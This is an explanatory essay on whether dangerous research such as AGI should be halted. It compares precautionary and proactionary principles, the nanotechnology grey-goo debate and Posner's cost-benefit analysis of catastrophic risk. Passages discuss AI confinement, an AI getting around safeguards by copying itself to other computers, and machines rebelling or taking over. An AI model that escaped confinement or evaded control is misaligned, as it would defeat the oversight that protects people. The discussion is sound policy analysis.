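Clarke objected that the second condition excludes most of the disputes in which people appeal to precaution. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, care about feeding the world but doubt that the crops will do it. AGI seems to fail the same condition, since Kurzweil and others expected enormous benefits. It might pass if people expected to get those benefits anyway, a few decades later and more safely, since they would lose only time. Gardiner also admitted that he had no good way to tell realistic dangers from unrealistic ones, and people disputed whether the dangers of AGI were realistic.

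John Weckert and Jim Moor, writing about nanotechnology in 2006, looked for an answer in moral philosophy. As Clarke reports their argument, the paradox arises because an action that might cause one harm might also remove another, so forbidding it can be harmful too. They replied that these harms do not carry equal weight. People have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to do good, and the negative duty is generally stronger. It is worse, for example, to drown a child than to fail to rescue one. A duty to avert harm that one's own past conduct may cause falls between the two. Applied to AGI, this argument would favour caution, because a company that built a lethal machine would violate a negative duty, while a government that delayed a cure by stopping the company would only fall short in a positive one.

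Clarke gave two reasons why this does not work in general. First, the duties on both sides are sometimes of the same kind. The United States had helped to cause climate change, but it was also partly responsible for the social conditions in which deep emission cuts might lead to unrest, so it had an intermediate duty either way. A state that wanted AGI as a defence against pathogens its own laboratories had engineered would be in a similar position. Second, negative duties do not always take priority. If a curious bystander is about to set off a bomb by accident, it seems right to knock him out with a rock to save everyone nearby. Somebody therefore has to judge how much each duty weighs in each case, and people will disagree.

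Clarke had been writing since 2005 about precaution and future technologies, including AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. His conclusions pose a dilemma for anyone who uses the precautionary principle to support Joy's call for relinquishment. A version of the principle strong enough to halt the research also forbids halting it, and a consistent version adds little to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The second problem is less serious than it seems, because a cost-benefit analysis that gives weight to unproven dangers might itself support a halt.

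### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure in the Extropy Institute, a group that championed technological progress, wanted to replace the precautionary principle. According to The Technium, Kevin Kelly's website on technology, More drafted his alternative in 2004 and revised it in 2005. It came out of a critical discussion of the precautionary principle at the institute's first Vital Progress Summit. The July text of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) promises nine component principles but lists ten:

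- Freedom to innovate: those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof.
- Objectivity: decision makers use explicit forecasts and disinterested experts, and do not go by public emotion.
- Comprehensiveness: they consider all reasonable alternatives, including no action, and estimate what society loses by abandoning a technology.
- Openness: everyone who may be affected can contribute.
- Simplicity: the method is no more complex than necessary.
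- Triage: known and proven threats come before hypothetical ones.
- Symmetrical treatment: technological risks count on the same basis as natural ones.
- Proportionality: a restriction is worth considering only if the harm has both significant probability and significant severity. Where the activity also brings benefits, harms that people could adapt to count for less.
- Prioritisation: among remedies, threats to people come before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible before transient.
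- Renewal: decision makers set a point at which they will look at the decision again.

A moderate defender of precaution could accept several of these. Renewal resembles the temporary measures in the Swiss report, and the comprehensiveness clause shares the words "including no action" with the Wingspread Statement. The two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof. More (2006) complained that precaution treats a new idea as guilty until proven innocent, and he called Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of knowledge "a frightening view". He also claimed that his own principle had no inherent bias towards either innovation or caution. That is hard to reconcile with his first clause, because the burden of proof, which matters little when the evidence is good, decides the outcome when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

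More's better argument concerns opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose one course over another. A writer for Econlib (2007), an economics website, saw this as the idea behind the whole principle: progress prevented by a restriction is as much a loss as any damage the technology does. More argued that consistent precaution in the past would have left people without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is a fair reply to the strong principle, but it is weaker as evidence about AGI, because such a list can only include technologies that humanity survived.

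Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska developed More's rule into a political philosophy in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). More had mostly wanted to protect innovators from restriction. Fuller and Lipinska gave the state a larger role. It would encourage people to take risks with technologies that might transform human nature, and help those who were harmed. They also expected the divide between precautionary and proactionary people to replace the one between left and right. In an essay for the IEET, Fuller later observed that talk of existential risk, and of halting AI research because of it, had given the precautionary principle "a new lease on life". His and Lipinska's plan to help people harmed by failed risks would not address a catastrophe that left no survivors.

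### An AGI project under both principles

Suppose a company wants to build an AGI that will cure diseases and relieve poverty if the project succeeds but may kill everyone if it fails, and nobody can estimate the probability of that catastrophe. Baum (2014) called this kind of choice the "great downside dilemma", in which people can either use a technology and risk catastrophe or do without it and go on suffering. The government could let the company proceed, forbid the project, or delay it for ten years of safety research.

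The Rio rule would support any cost-effective safeguard and leave the main decision open. The Seas at Risk rule would forbid the project. If officials applied it consistently, it would also forbid the ban, because people would die of diseases that the AGI might have cured. A rule with a threshold and a proportionate remedy would probably recommend the delay if officials accepted the arguments for danger as evidence.

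More's principle would let the company proceed. The objectors must prove their case, and they have no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The triage clause puts existing diseases ahead of a hypothetical catastrophe. The proportionality clause excludes any restriction, since nobody has shown that the probability is significant. The prioritisation clause does favour action against irreversible harms, but it helps only in choosing among the remedies that remain.

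Max More would expect the company to learn from its mistakes, because he thought people find out what a technology does by trying it. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes a similar division between those who would act and fix problems along the way, as More would, and those who would resolve the problems first. The first approach requires that people survive the problems long enough to fix them.

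An example with invented figures shows why the severity of a failure matters. Suppose a working AGI would bring the same benefit every year for the next thousand years, so that a ten-year delay would lose 1 per cent of the total. If a failed project merely set everyone back ten years, going ahead at once could never turn out worse than waiting, because even certain failure would lose no more than the delay. If failure instead killed everyone, it would lose the whole thousand years, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of failure by about one percentage point. Nobody knows the probability of failure in either case, but it affects the decision only if failure would kill everyone.

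The case for delay also assumes that people can lift the restriction later and still get nearly all the benefits. More could reply that a society that stops experimenting may lose the ability to judge technologies well, and that some other disaster may strike while it waits. Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies of a curable disease during the ten years, though not for humanity. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the permanent loss of everyone's future is a different kind of harm from the loss of many lives.

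## How did the nanotechnology debate of the 2000s shape thinking about AGI?

Joy, Kurzweil and More all wrote about nanotechnology alongside AI, but lawyers and officials had done much more work on nanotechnology than on AI. By the end of 2004, nanotechnology had draft safety rules, a campaign for a moratorium, an American statute and a British official inquiry. AGI had none of these, so nanotechnology was the closest example for anyone thinking about how to control AGI.

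### Drexler's replicators

Molecular nanotechnology was a proposal to design machines that build things by joining molecules together, as living cells do when they grow something as large as a redwood tree. Ordinary manufacturing instead cuts, casts or grinds material into shape. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that the laws of physics do not forbid moving matter atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about "assemblers", programmed devices roughly the size of a bacterium that would put molecules in place.

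A single assembler could make almost nothing a person would notice, so Drexler supposed that assemblers would first copy themselves. He imagined one that could do this in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, the number of assemblers would have doubled 36 times, to about 68 billion. With enough energy and raw material, they would weigh more than a tonne within a day and more than the Earth within two.

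The feared accident, which Drexler called "grey goo", is a replicator that escapes and can feed on whatever it finds outdoors. It would only need to be slightly better than its living competitors, and would not have to be intelligent. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) repeats Drexler's warning that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants.

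Drexler first responded to the danger by keeping quiet. The law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003) wrote in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that Drexler then changed his mind, soon realising that other people could have the same idea and later finding that Feynman had anticipated it decades earlier. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that suppression would fail for a similar reason, since chemists, biologists and computer engineers in many countries were all moving towards assemblers for their own purposes. A country that stopped would therefore lose its lead to others, who might be less careful.

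Drexler wanted the careful countries to stay ahead and build defences before anyone could build weapons. Researchers would work in sealed laboratories that let information out but no assemblers. The public would get "limited assemblers", which could make useful things but not copies of themselves or anything dangerous. "Active shields", the artificial immune system that Joy later rejected, would hunt down any hostile replicators that appeared. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book by Drexler and two co-authors, develops part of this plan. Inspectors would keep experimental devices apart from approved products, and anyone could get the approved products cheaply, so few people would have a reason to break the rules.

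### Voluntary rules and a call for a moratorium

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for nanotechnology. In February 1999, the institute helped bring a dozen people, including Drexler and Reynolds, to Monterey, California, to draft guidelines. They were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared. They invited Joy to a discussion in May 2000, where he suggested using insurance to give developers a financial reason to comply. The institute published version 3.7 of the guidelines in June.

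The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The drafters described several ways to ensure this. A device could depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, so that it could not work outside the factory. It could also use the broadcast architecture that Kurzweil favoured, or stop working on a fixed date. A replicator that carried its own blueprint was to encrypt it, so that any copying error would make the whole blueprint unusable. Otherwise, an error might produce a slightly different machine that still worked, and natural selection could then act on the variants.

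The guidelines were voluntary. The drafters hoped that research sponsors would adopt them, that insurers would offer discounts to firms that complied, and that lawmakers might eventually use them as the basis for enforceable rules with random inspections. They did not endorse a treaty. They wrote that a completely effective ban would in theory remove the risk, but that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

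The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had assessed them. Reynolds thought such calls were mostly meant to attract attention, and cited a supporter who had said so to the *New York Times*. A study commissioned by Greenpeace from Imperial College London researchers called the moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging", but warned that one might come anyway if the industry failed to regulate itself. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who had tried to calculate how fast runaway replicators could spread, recommended a narrower international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage for themselves.

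The United States chose to fund nanotechnology. Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in November 2003, authorising nearly $3.7 billion, and President Bush signed it the next month. The Act restricted no research, but it required officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". It also commissioned a study that was to cover self-replicating machines. Lawmakers thus took notice of superhuman AI years before most AI researchers would discuss it in public, but as a possible by-product of nanotechnology.

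The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their report of July 2004, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It focused on very small particles, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. It recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals, and that factories and laboratories avoid releasing them until more was known.

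### Reynolds on prohibition, secrecy and modest regulation

Reynolds gave the fullest legal comparison of the options. He had helped write the Foresight guidelines, so he was not neutral, but his arguments don't depend on his neutrality.

He expected a prohibition to fail for four reasons. First, lawmakers could not define what to ban. A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the preparatory work legal, while a broader ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Second, researchers could hide the work, because the microscopes it needed were cheap and often homemade, and inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to look for. Third, a system of prior approval would slow honest scientists without stopping secret ones. Fourth, a ban had to be universal and perfect. If it stopped 99.999 per cent of the research but missed a few projects run by rogue states,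 he thought it would do at least as much harm as no ban, because everyone else would have no countermeasures.

This last argument is weaker than the figures suggest. They measure the number of projects rather than their progress, and a few hidden teams cut off from the rest of science might take decades longer than an open worldwide field to make the same progress. Rogue states would not follow the modest regulation that Reynolds preferred either. His case therefore depends on the belief that law-abiding countries could develop defences that work if they were free to do research.

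Military control would have meant classified research and laws modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. Reynolds retold a story from 1953 about a scientist who had left the American weapons programme and asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to store calculations he had since made in his own laboratory. The request caused consternation because he had no security clearance and could not get one, so he had broken the law by producing his own results. Reynolds thought such rules would be even harder to apply to nanotechnology, which needs less equipment and whose basic ideas were already in circulation. He also thought secrecy would leave faults undiscovered and might put a cure for old age in the hands of Pentagon officials, who could offer it to their political supporters.

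The remaining option was modest regulation with plenty of civilian research, modelled on biotechnology. Most biologists had observed the moratorium that preceded the Asilomar meeting of 1975, and the meeting's guidelines became binding in 1976 on work funded by the National Institutes of Health. Private companies did not have to follow them, but many did. The authorities relaxed the rules as fears faded, and an industry developed. Reynolds liked how much professional custom had achieved, because colleagues in a laboratory notice misconduct that a government inspector would miss. He conceded that the system had worked so quietly that the public hardly discussed genetically modified food until it was on sale, and opponents of the food then took the initiative.

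Biotechnology is a less encouraging precedent than Reynolds suggested. He held that the early fears about it were overblown. If he was right, the experiments would have done little harm under almost any rules, so their harmless outcome does not show that light rules would contain a dangerous technology. He also believed that the main problem with nanotechnology was deliberate abuse, but a professional code works best on people who already want to behave well.

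He also drew on Sunstein's work on regulations that defeat their own purpose. For example, American regulators controlled only ten of the many suspected workplace toxins because extremely strict standards would have made each new rule so expensive. He concluded that officials should proceed in small steps and learn from experience, but this faces the same objection as More's trust in learning from mistakes.

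Reynolds wrote only briefly about AI itself. He thought it "not obvious" that intelligence has much to do with world domination, since the people who rule the world did not get there by being clever. But people differ fairly little from one another in intelligence, and Joy was worried about something far more intelligent than humans. Differences that large have clearly mattered, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees.

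### Marchant and the slowness of law

Reynolds worried that governments would act too soon, while Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, was more concerned that they could not act fast enough. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he edited with two colleagues, Marchant gave two causes for the "pacing problem" named in the book's subtitle. Statutes are written for a fairly static world and seldom adapt by themselves, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them had been getting slower while technology got faster.

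*Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2006), by Marchant and Douglas Sylvester, lists reasons for international rules: harm can cross borders, states can share expertise, and common standards discourage both trade disputes and a "race to the bottom" in which countries compete by regulating less. With Sylvester and Kenneth Abbott, Marchant also explored a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general commitments and a forum for discussion and gains specific protocols as knowledge improves. This addresses part of the pacing problem, because states need not agree on the details before they start.

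A framework convention would help less with AGI than with nanotechnology, because it can grow only if the technology arrives slowly enough for states to add protocols. In the hard takeoff that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy, there would be no time. Starting early also risks writing rules for the wrong technology. The people at Monterey wrote careful rules for nanotechnology replicators, but the field then developed in another direction.

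### How grey goo lost its place

Technical work had already weakened the original fear. Freitas calculated that replicators eating the biosphere would need about twenty months to finish if they worked slowly enough to raise global temperatures by only about 4°C. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect. Reynolds cited this study to support the view that grey goo was almost impossible to create by accident and difficult to create even on purpose. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued publicly that Drexler's assemblers could not work at all.

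In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. Fixed machines in a small factory could build the parts of a larger one, and this would be simpler, more efficient and safer. That June, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted from serious matters such as strategic competition. He still worried about what states or terrorists might make deliberately.

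By then products containing nanoparticles were on sale. The European Commission mentioned cosmetics, clothing and sporting goods, and described the risks in terms of public health, safety at work and the environment. The revised Foresight guidelines reflected this change. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) distinguished between existing nanoparticles, future molecular factories, and replicators, and reported that toxicology had become an early priority. He also turned the guidelines into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He admitted that explicitly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines hard for organisations to accept.

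The nearer-term problems of nanotechnology were also hard to regulate. The European Environment Agency's *Nanotechnology*, a chapter on early warnings, found that politicians still had not dealt with many of the shortcomings in legislation and risk assessment.

Concern about grey goo faded for two separate reasons. Engineers found that nobody needed to build the dangerous device, and no assembler appeared. Only the first reason is a finding about safety, and there was no equivalent finding for AGI. The history of grey goo therefore gives little reason to expect that fears about AGI will also prove speculative and give way to a real problem.

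### What AGI writers borrowed

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" apparently first appeared in print in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which the physicist Mark Gubrud gave at a Foresight Institute conference. Gubrud feared that the new technologies would upset the balance of power and start an arms race, and thought that preventing one would take unprecedented cooperation between states. The AI researchers who popularized the term a few years later arrived at it independently, so his earlier use shows only that some people were already thinking about the two technologies together.

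Citations give firmer evidence that writing on AGI drew on the nanotechnology debate. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), on how to confine an AI, traced the idea to *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler had suggested confining machines of superhuman intelligence so that people could study and use their output safely. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks cited the same book and, in its principle of differential development, shared Drexler's view that defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many powers have the means of attack. Kurzweil took his main example of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight rule on replication. Hughes's chapter, from which Sotala and Yampolskiy took the objection that a ban moves research abroad, first appeared in a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology.

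Bostrom also saw nanotechnology as a reason to want superintelligence early. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) he argued that if superintelligence came first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. As an invented example, if nanotechnology carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster and superintelligence 20 per cent, the chance of survival would be 80 per cent if superintelligence came first and removed the nanotechnology risk, and 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology came first. But if the extra years before superintelligence reduced its risk to 10 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would be safer, with an 81 per cent chance of survival.

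*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013) grouped bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together, as Joy had in the earlier nanotechnology debate. Wilson proposed one treaty for all three, although he thought only bioengineering posed an immediate threat of catastrophe. In his opening pages, he cited an article on nanotechnology governance and a white paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency as background on what nanotechnology is and why it might be dangerous. For AI he relied on Yudkowsky.

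Other similarities are weak evidence that the nanotechnology debate influenced thinking about AGI. McGinnis, like Reynolds, was a law professor who thought a ban unworkable, but both were responding to Joy, which is enough to explain their agreement. Goertzel and Pitt's fear that AGI might take less time to complete than a treaty resembles Marchant's pacing problem, but anyone familiar with treaty negotiations could have the same concern. Lawyers also asked whether existing weapons conventions might already cover nanotechnology, as Robert Pinson did in 2004.

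### Autonomy in replicators and generality in AGI

Jacobstein defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to copy itself and the instructions for doing so. A designer can leave out either one. Jacobstein also said that a machine taken out of a molecular factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, described 137 properties in which replicator designs can differ, and an engineer might add a control at any of them.

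AGI has no such part to remove, because the generality that researchers want would also help a machine get around a safeguard. A program that can reach other computers already meets something like Jacobstein's definition, since it carries its own instructions and any suitable machine can run a copy. The Foresight rule against replication in an uncontrolled environment would then mean keeping the program off the internet, or making it depend on rare hardware as a replicator might depend on a vitamin. Both are forms of confinement, which Kurzweil expected a strong AI to defeat.

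But a system can be general without being autonomous, so a better version of the analogy is possible. A system might answer questions in every field without pursuing any plan of its own, like the survey's Oracle AI. Drexler later proposed something similar in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), repeating his argument about factories with services in place of machine tools. He argued that developers could provide the whole range of intelligent work through many separate services, each with a limited task, without ever building a single agent with long-term goals.

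Caution is easier when the safe design is also the profitable one. Drexler and Phoenix could argue that a factory without free-living replicators would be cheaper and simpler, so a manufacturer would have no reason to build the dangerous kind. But an AI that must wait for a person to approve each step is slower than one that acts by itself, and a company or an army in a race might want to remove the person. Caution would then put AGI developers at a disadvantage that nanotechnologists did not face.

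AGI would also be harder to inspect than nanotechnology. An expert could examine the design of a molecular machine and tell whether it contained its own blueprint and could feed itself. Before 2015, no one could identify the feature that would make a program generally intelligent, or tell from its code how close it was. AGI research was also easier to conceal because it did not require even a homemade microscope, so Reynolds's objections about definition and concealment applied to AGI at least as strongly as to nanotechnology.

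## Can cost-benefit analysis justify stopping research over a small chance of catastrophe?

Most of the lawyers and engineers who argued about nanotechnology did not assign the danger a monetary value. Economists had a rule for doing so, which was to multiply the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause and stop the project if this expected loss exceeded the project's net benefit.

The rule works well for disasters that recur. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposed that a tsunami like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. An official can compare that toll with the annual cost of protection. Sirens and public education are clearly worth the money, but moving people away from the coast usually costs too much.

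There is no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate the probability of one, so the estimate is a matter of judgement. The loss is so large that tiny differences in that estimate decide the result of the analysis. If extinction costs $600 trillion, raising its annual probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million adds $540 million a year to the expected loss, yet few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those two probabilities. Treating the loss as infinite is worse, because any probability above zero would then justify stopping any project, including one meant to prevent extinction from another cause.

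### Posner's particle accelerator

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied the rule to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Physicists had considered whether a collision might produce a "strangelet", a particle of an unfamiliar kind of matter that would convert everything it touched into the same matter, until the whole Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely.

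Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of the book, sets out Posner's figures. He assumed that the collider would run for ten years, and he discounted future money at 3 per cent a year:

- Building the collider cost $600 million, and running it would cost $130 million a year, or $1.1 billion in present value. The total is $1.7 billion.
- The benefits were $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in present value. Without any risk, the collider was therefore worth $400 million more than it cost.
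- Extinction would cost $600 trillion. Posner took the world's six billion people, doubled the number as a rough allowance for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000.
- The chance of a strangelet disaster was 1 in 10 million a year. That gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years.

Including the risk turned a gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million, so Posner concluded that the collider should close, at least temporarily. But the margin is thin, since on the same figures the collider would break even at a probability of about 1 in 12 million a year. It would also pass if the calculation did not double the population, because the expected loss would then fall to $250 million.

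Posner picked his 1 in 10 million as a value between the estimates of two teams of physicists and had no measurement behind it, as Parson (2007), a law professor at the University of Michigan, explains in *The Big One*, a long review. Both teams reasoned from the survival of the Moon and other bodies, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. A team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, concluded that the chance was at most 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team's main limit was 1 in 500,000, and under other assumptions it got 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion. These are upper bounds, so the true figure could be far lower or zero.

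The value of a life was just as uncertain. American studies of how much people pay to avoid small risks suggested about $7 million, and Posner used $2 million when he discussed asteroids. The table gives the present value of the strangelet risk over ten years under different assumptions, keeping Posner's figure of twelve billion lives and his discount rate. The collider should close wherever the value exceeds $400 million.

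| Annual chance of disaster | $50,000 per life | $2 million per life | $7 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | $10 billion | $410 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | $510 million | $20 billion | $72 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | $10 million | $410 million | $1.4 billion |
| 1 in 500 billion | $10,000 | $410,000 | $1.4 million |

If the chance of catastrophe is at CERN's upper limit of 1 in 500 million, cost-benefit analysis favors running the collider when a life is valued at $50,000 and closing it when a life is valued at $7 million. At $2 million, the costs and benefits are almost equal. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore get it using only defensible numbers.

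Posner set the value low because people accept very small risks for almost nothing. Parson found this unpersuasive. People do pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but the ordinary value of a life already accounts for that. At $7 million per life, a person would pay $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death and 70 cents to avoid a one-in-10-million chance. Posner's figure reduces the 70 cents to half a cent, and he gives no good reason for the extra cut. The low value also leads to an odd result elsewhere in his book, where an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people costs $3 quadrillion, five times as much as human extinction.

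Counting future generations could change the answer far more. Posner cited an estimate by the physicist Adrian Kent that 100 quadrillion people might live before the Sun destroys the Earth. If each life is valued at $50,000 without discounting, even a risk of 1 in 500 billion costs $10 billion a year, and no collider could pass a cost-benefit test. Discounting at 5 per cent a year leads to the opposite extreme, where one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in five hundred years. Posner conceded that it was unclear how much people should care about remote descendants.

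*The End of the World*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, reported that experimental physicists at Harvard unanimously rejected Posner's estimate. George Brandenburg, who directed the university's high-energy physics laboratory, did not believe that any accelerator carried such a risk. But Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010, writing about colliders, that a theory can be wrong even when physicists are confident in it. If the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year if it were, the total risk is again 1 in 10 million a year, but nobody can measure those two probabilities either.

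Posner pointed out that four years of collisions without a catastrophe could not refute a probability this small, and Stone replied that they should lower it somewhat. Both are right, but how much the safe years should lower the probability depends on the kind of uncertainty. They are excellent evidence if dangerous strangelets would appear in the first few collisions or never, but almost no evidence if each collision carries the same tiny risk.

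### What spending implies about probability

Posner also used what he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". He divided what society spends each year to prevent a disaster by the loss it would cause, instead of guessing its probability. The result is the probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher, society is probably spending too little.

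The method gives a clear result for asteroids. Governments, almost entirely the American one, spent about $4 million a year on the problem. Dividing that by $3 quadrillion, the cost of a strike that kills 1.5 billion people, gives an implied probability of roughly 1 in 800 million a year. A British task force had estimated the real figure at 1 in 250,000. No reasonable change in the value of a life would close that gap. Posner used the same method for bioterrorism. According to a report in Reason on a talk he gave about the book, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and compared it with federal spending of $2 billion a year. The implied probability is 2 in a million, and Posner thought the real one was much higher.

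The method is flawed in a way that matters for research bans, because it compares total spending with total loss when it should consider what the next dollar would achieve. The right amount to spend is zero if no precaution would lower the risk, however terrible the disaster, and far below the expected loss if a cheap precaution would remove the risk. Parson expressed this as a formula. If a 1 per cent increase in spending cuts the probability of disaster by *a* per cent, the best level of spending divided by the loss is *a* times that probability. Posner's ratio is therefore correct only when *a* equals one.

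The method added nothing in the case of the collider. Posner held that nobody was spending anything to reduce the risk, which implies a probability of zero, and the only evident precaution was to stop the experiments. Parson thought that such a decision would depend on whether a society valued prudence above the pursuit of knowledge, and that people would use the figures to justify a choice they had already made.

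### A board with power to forbid research

Posner had a stronger argument about who should decide. Brookhaven chose the four physicists who first assessed the collider's safety, and all of them arguably stood to gain professionally if it succeeded. He wanted neutral experts to examine the laboratory's planned upgrade, which would raise the collision rate up to fortyfold, and he thought the upgrade should wait until physicists knew more. Since he could not calculate an exact answer, he used what he called a "tolerable-windows" approach, in which officials use what they know about costs and benefits to rule out measures that are far too weak or far too strict, then choose something in between.

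Posner's most drastic proposal, as Slate's *Risky Business* reported, was a federal review board that would forbid any scientific research posing an "undue risk" to human survival. Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*, a hostile review, describes the board's task as a cost-benefit analysis of each risky project. Posner also proposed requiring law students to show competence in a natural science, and creating a science court without juries, in which a judge trained in a science would sit at a round table with neutrally chosen experts. He proposed two international agencies, one for the environment and one for biological weapons. The weapons agency would set standards for laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal pathogens, and regulate what researchers published. According to Stone, Posner offered all these ideas for discussion and did not expect immediate action.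 Slate's reviewer thought few of them had a realistic chance in America.

The board had a weakness that came from the accelerator calculation. If "undue risk" means that expected losses exceed benefits, two honest panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, made a broader complaint. According to the Center for Effective Government's summary, she argued that Posner's book convincingly undermined the method he kept insisting on. Even without a reliable calculation, a board might still be useful if its main job were to make somebody other than the laboratory look at the evidence.

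Posner included AI in his list of scientific accidents and thought that slowing technology might be the right response to such dangers. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* collects the relevant passages. Posner thought that robots might some day, perhaps within decades, match and then exceed human intelligence, and he wrote that people might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". He also saw that a robot could be destructive without being conscious. MIRI noted that he seemed to know almost none of the earlier literature except Kurzweil. It also noted that he worried mainly about machines rebelling, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about machines taking resources people need.

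He nevertheless left AI out of his calculations. He concentrated on asteroids, accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would require decades more scientific progress. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that he thought dedicated efforts on AGI could wait while people gathered more information. In *Catastrophe*, an otherwise admiring review, the blogger Peter (2005) was disappointed by how little attention AI received.

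Posner wanted to delay the collider upgrade while physicists studied the danger, but for AI he would have let research continue and delayed the precautions until more was known. Delaying precautions was defensible in 2004, when nobody was close to building an AGI, but only if the information would arrive well before the danger did. Posner seems to have felt this tension. His chapter on remedies, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, opens by saying that the worst dangers are decades away, so there is time to prepare, but that "we must begin."

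### Planning for the worst case

Cass Sunstein had argued that strong precaution forbids every course of action. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower rules for the largest harms. Under the first, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

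Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave three grounds for the second rule. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even when they know its probability. Second, politicians delay precautions because the costs come now and the benefits come long after they have left office. Third, risk, where people can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they cannot.

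On the first two grounds, officials should do ordinary cost-benefit analysis more carefully and perhaps add a margin of safety. On the third, real uncertainty, Sunstein went further and, like Gardiner, was willing to use the maximin rule. He developed the idea in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), limiting it to cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, one option's worst case is far worse than the others', and avoiding that outcome does not require enormous sacrifices. He opposed a broader rule against every action with a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. A reviewer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, agreed that such a rule would paralyse decision makers but found some of his replacements rather ad hoc.

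In 2007, AGI easily met Sunstein's condition about probability. Whether it met his condition about sacrifice depended on the remedy. Safety research was inexpensive, so his principle would have supported funding it. A permanent ban might deprive people of everything Kurzweil hoped for, so the principle gave it much weaker support. Sunstein's idea of an option fits AGI better than the case for a ban or for indifference. It would have justified modest spending to keep governments able to restrict AGI later if the evidence became more worrying.

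Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 2009 that the ordinary cost-benefit calculation has no finite answer for some catastrophes. He was writing about climate change, and he called his result the "dismal theorem". It depends on a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman thought fat tails come naturally from ignorance, since a few observations of a system cannot rule out extremes. The theorem also depends on a common assumption about welfare, that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing.

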